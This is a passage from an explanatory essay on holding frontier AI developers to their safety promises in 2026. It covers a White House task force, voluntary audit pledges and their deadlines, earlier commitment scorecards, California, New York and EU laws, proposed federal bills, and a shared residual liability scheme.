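On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). So Ferguson, who had been suspicious of the companies' motives, now helps oversee their promises. The task force started work that month with a 120-day deadline and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

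The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the task force. They appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in its place:

| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to check how safe its models are |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
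| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | *Try* to convene a committee of independent board members to check how well it is complying |

These pledges are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the year-end deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31 for work that starts the following June. Each company also chooses its own auditor, much as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

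### What a promise adds without an enforcer

Even if developers already had a moral duty to control their models, a promise to do so can make a vague duty definite. If a company promises to hire an auditor by 1 January, anyone can check on that date whether it has, whereas nobody can say on what day a company fails in a general duty to be careful. Ross counted keeping promises among the basic duties, so a company that breaks a promise has done an additional wrong.

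A promise can also change what rivals expect. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to be careful, being careful was the better choice only for a company that thought its rival was more than 50% likely to be careful too. If signing an accord raised that confidence from 40% to 60%, both companies would choose to be careful, even with no penalty for breaking the promise. But signing required no sacrifice, so a company planning to cut corners would have signed as well. Rivals can learn much more from a promise that requires a sacrifice or can be checked.

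Some promises have legal force even if the people making them didn't intend it. The FTC can act against a company that deceives customers, and has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. So a developer may be in legal trouble if it announces an audit that never happened, but not if it never promised one. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

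Two earlier rounds of promises suggest what to expect. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored how far each company's public statements and actions showed that it had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. For protecting *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

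These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security, so the true record is probably better than 17%. But outsiders, including competitors, can't tell a company that keeps its promise in secret from one that doesn't keep it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. In 2025, METR counted twelve frameworks from these twenty companies. xAI published a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve on 65 criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had said how much risk it would tolerate, or at what point it would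 stop development. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored 52%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

Companies seem to keep promises reasonably well when the result is public, cheap and due by a set date, and less well when it is vague or expensive. Most of the December pledges are of the first kind, so the signatories will probably meet most of them. But that will be very little evidence of what a company would do if its auditor found a serious fault in a model it wanted to release the following week.

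The voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 were of some use. Before them, few developers had published anything like a safety framework, and lawmakers in California and Europe later built on the frameworks that companies published.

### Laws that hold companies to their word

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but from January 2027 it will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates a state office to oversee them.

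The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, explains one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

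| Law | Who sets the thresholds | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act | The developer, but officials can challenge its assessment | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a Californian fine of $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of revenue is $600 million. The illustrative frontier developer that spent $18.2 million a year on safety checks would save money by skipping them and paying a few Californian fines. Bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits would also deter it, but the fine probably adds little.

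Singhal's objection applies to the American laws too. A state that enforces each company's own framework punishes a company that promised a lot and delivered most of it, but not one that promised little. He also notes that California's law creates no new liability for the harm AI causes. Even so, the law improves on the accord because a company can no longer quietly drop its framework while racing its competitors.

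Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI in early December 2026, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

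- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act wouldn't set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for what their models do to third parties without being told to.

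None of them looks likely to pass while Trump opposes federal legislation. Duball quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that changes in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force. That is a better reason for making laws easy to update than for having none.

### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks legal liability has to be part of any solution. Nobody yet knows how much liability AI companies face. OpenAI is fighting a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Liability is also a poor deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has.

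*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a way to raise the limit. If one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. American states already protect insurance customers this way. When an insurer fails, the surviving insurers contribute to a fund that pays its customers' claims.

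Suppose developer A causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $40 billion. Four other developers have to find the remaining $60 billion, which they divide according to a risk score:

| Developer | Risk score | Share of the $60 billion | Expected cost per year, if the chance of this disaster is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | $24 billion | $240 million |
| C | 30 | $18 billion | $180 million |
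| D | 20 | $12 billion | $120 million |
| E | 10 | $6 billion | $60 million |

Under shared liability, the victims get $100 billion instead of $40 billion, and B loses an average of $240 million a year because of A's carelessness. If B could halve the chance of the disaster by building a $100 million safety tool and giving it to A, B would save an average of $120 million in the first year alone. Without shared liability, B would gain little from making its rival safer. Friedman expects developers to start inspecting each other, agreeing on safety practices and insuring themselves jointly, without a regulator telling them how.

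A might be less careful if others share the bill, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Friedman's main answer is that the others pay nothing until A has run out of money, so A still stands to lose its whole $40 billion, as it does now. If the others instead paid for everything above $10 billion, A's expected loss would fall from $400 million a year to $100 million. He admits that bankrupting a developer could be a mistake if its staff and models then went to a less careful company, and suggests that the others could lend the money instead of giving it.

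Each American nuclear plant has about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This shared liability is one reason utilities were willing to let their competitors inspect them.

The proposal has some weaknesses. Friedman suggests estimating risk from computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue. These measure a company's size much better than its care, so a developer that doubled its safety team would still owe the same share. Regulators could add audit results to the formula, but the result would again depend on the auditors. Established companies might have to pay for a newcomer's mistakes, which would give them a strong reason to keep newcomers out and a respectable excuse for doing so. The pool could also be too small. Friedman cites an estimate that the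 coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and five companies with $40 billion each could cover just over 1% of that. Shared liability is best suited to disasters that would ruin one company but not the whole industry, and it needs a court that can establish whose model caused the harm.

### The case against compulsion

Even someone who thinks governments may justifiably force companies to contribute can doubt that governments would do it well. People can distrust companies and still oppose compulsion if they think officials would make things worse.

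Speed is their best argument. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after the lunch. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it tomorrow. Friedman gives the example of a law that requires audits only for models above a fixed number of parameters. Such a law becomes too narrow once developers get dangerous capabilities out of smaller models, whereas companies can revise a voluntary standard in a week.

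Making a standard mandatory also gives large companies more to gain from slanting it against smaller rivals, because a start-up can ignore a voluntary standard but not a law. A government with the power to block dangerous models could also block one whose answers embarrass the president. The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly officials can take a model away from every user, and the government still hasn't published its framework for testing. People who distrust the current administration, or the next one, have a sensible reason to hesitate before letting it license models.

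Finally, the threat of punishment can make companies less honest. A developer that might be fined for breaking its framework will write a vaguer one, and engineers who expect a lawsuit will put less in writing. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in California.

These objections are strong against a broad licensing power but much weaker against narrower duties. Punishing a company for hiding an incident or lying to an auditor doesn't take great expertise or much discretion. A law about such conduct also goes out of date slowly, because it doesn't mention parameters or capabilities. Relying on voluntary commitments has its own risk, because a model can harm people while everyone waits to see whether the companies keep their word.

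Congress could combine the two by passing a law now that makes the accord's commitments compulsory only for a developer that misses them, with auditors drawn from a common pool and fines in proportion to revenue. The law would barely affect companies that keep their commitments. But someone outside the companies would still have to decide whether they had kept them, and under the accord no outsider is entitled to see the auditors' reports.
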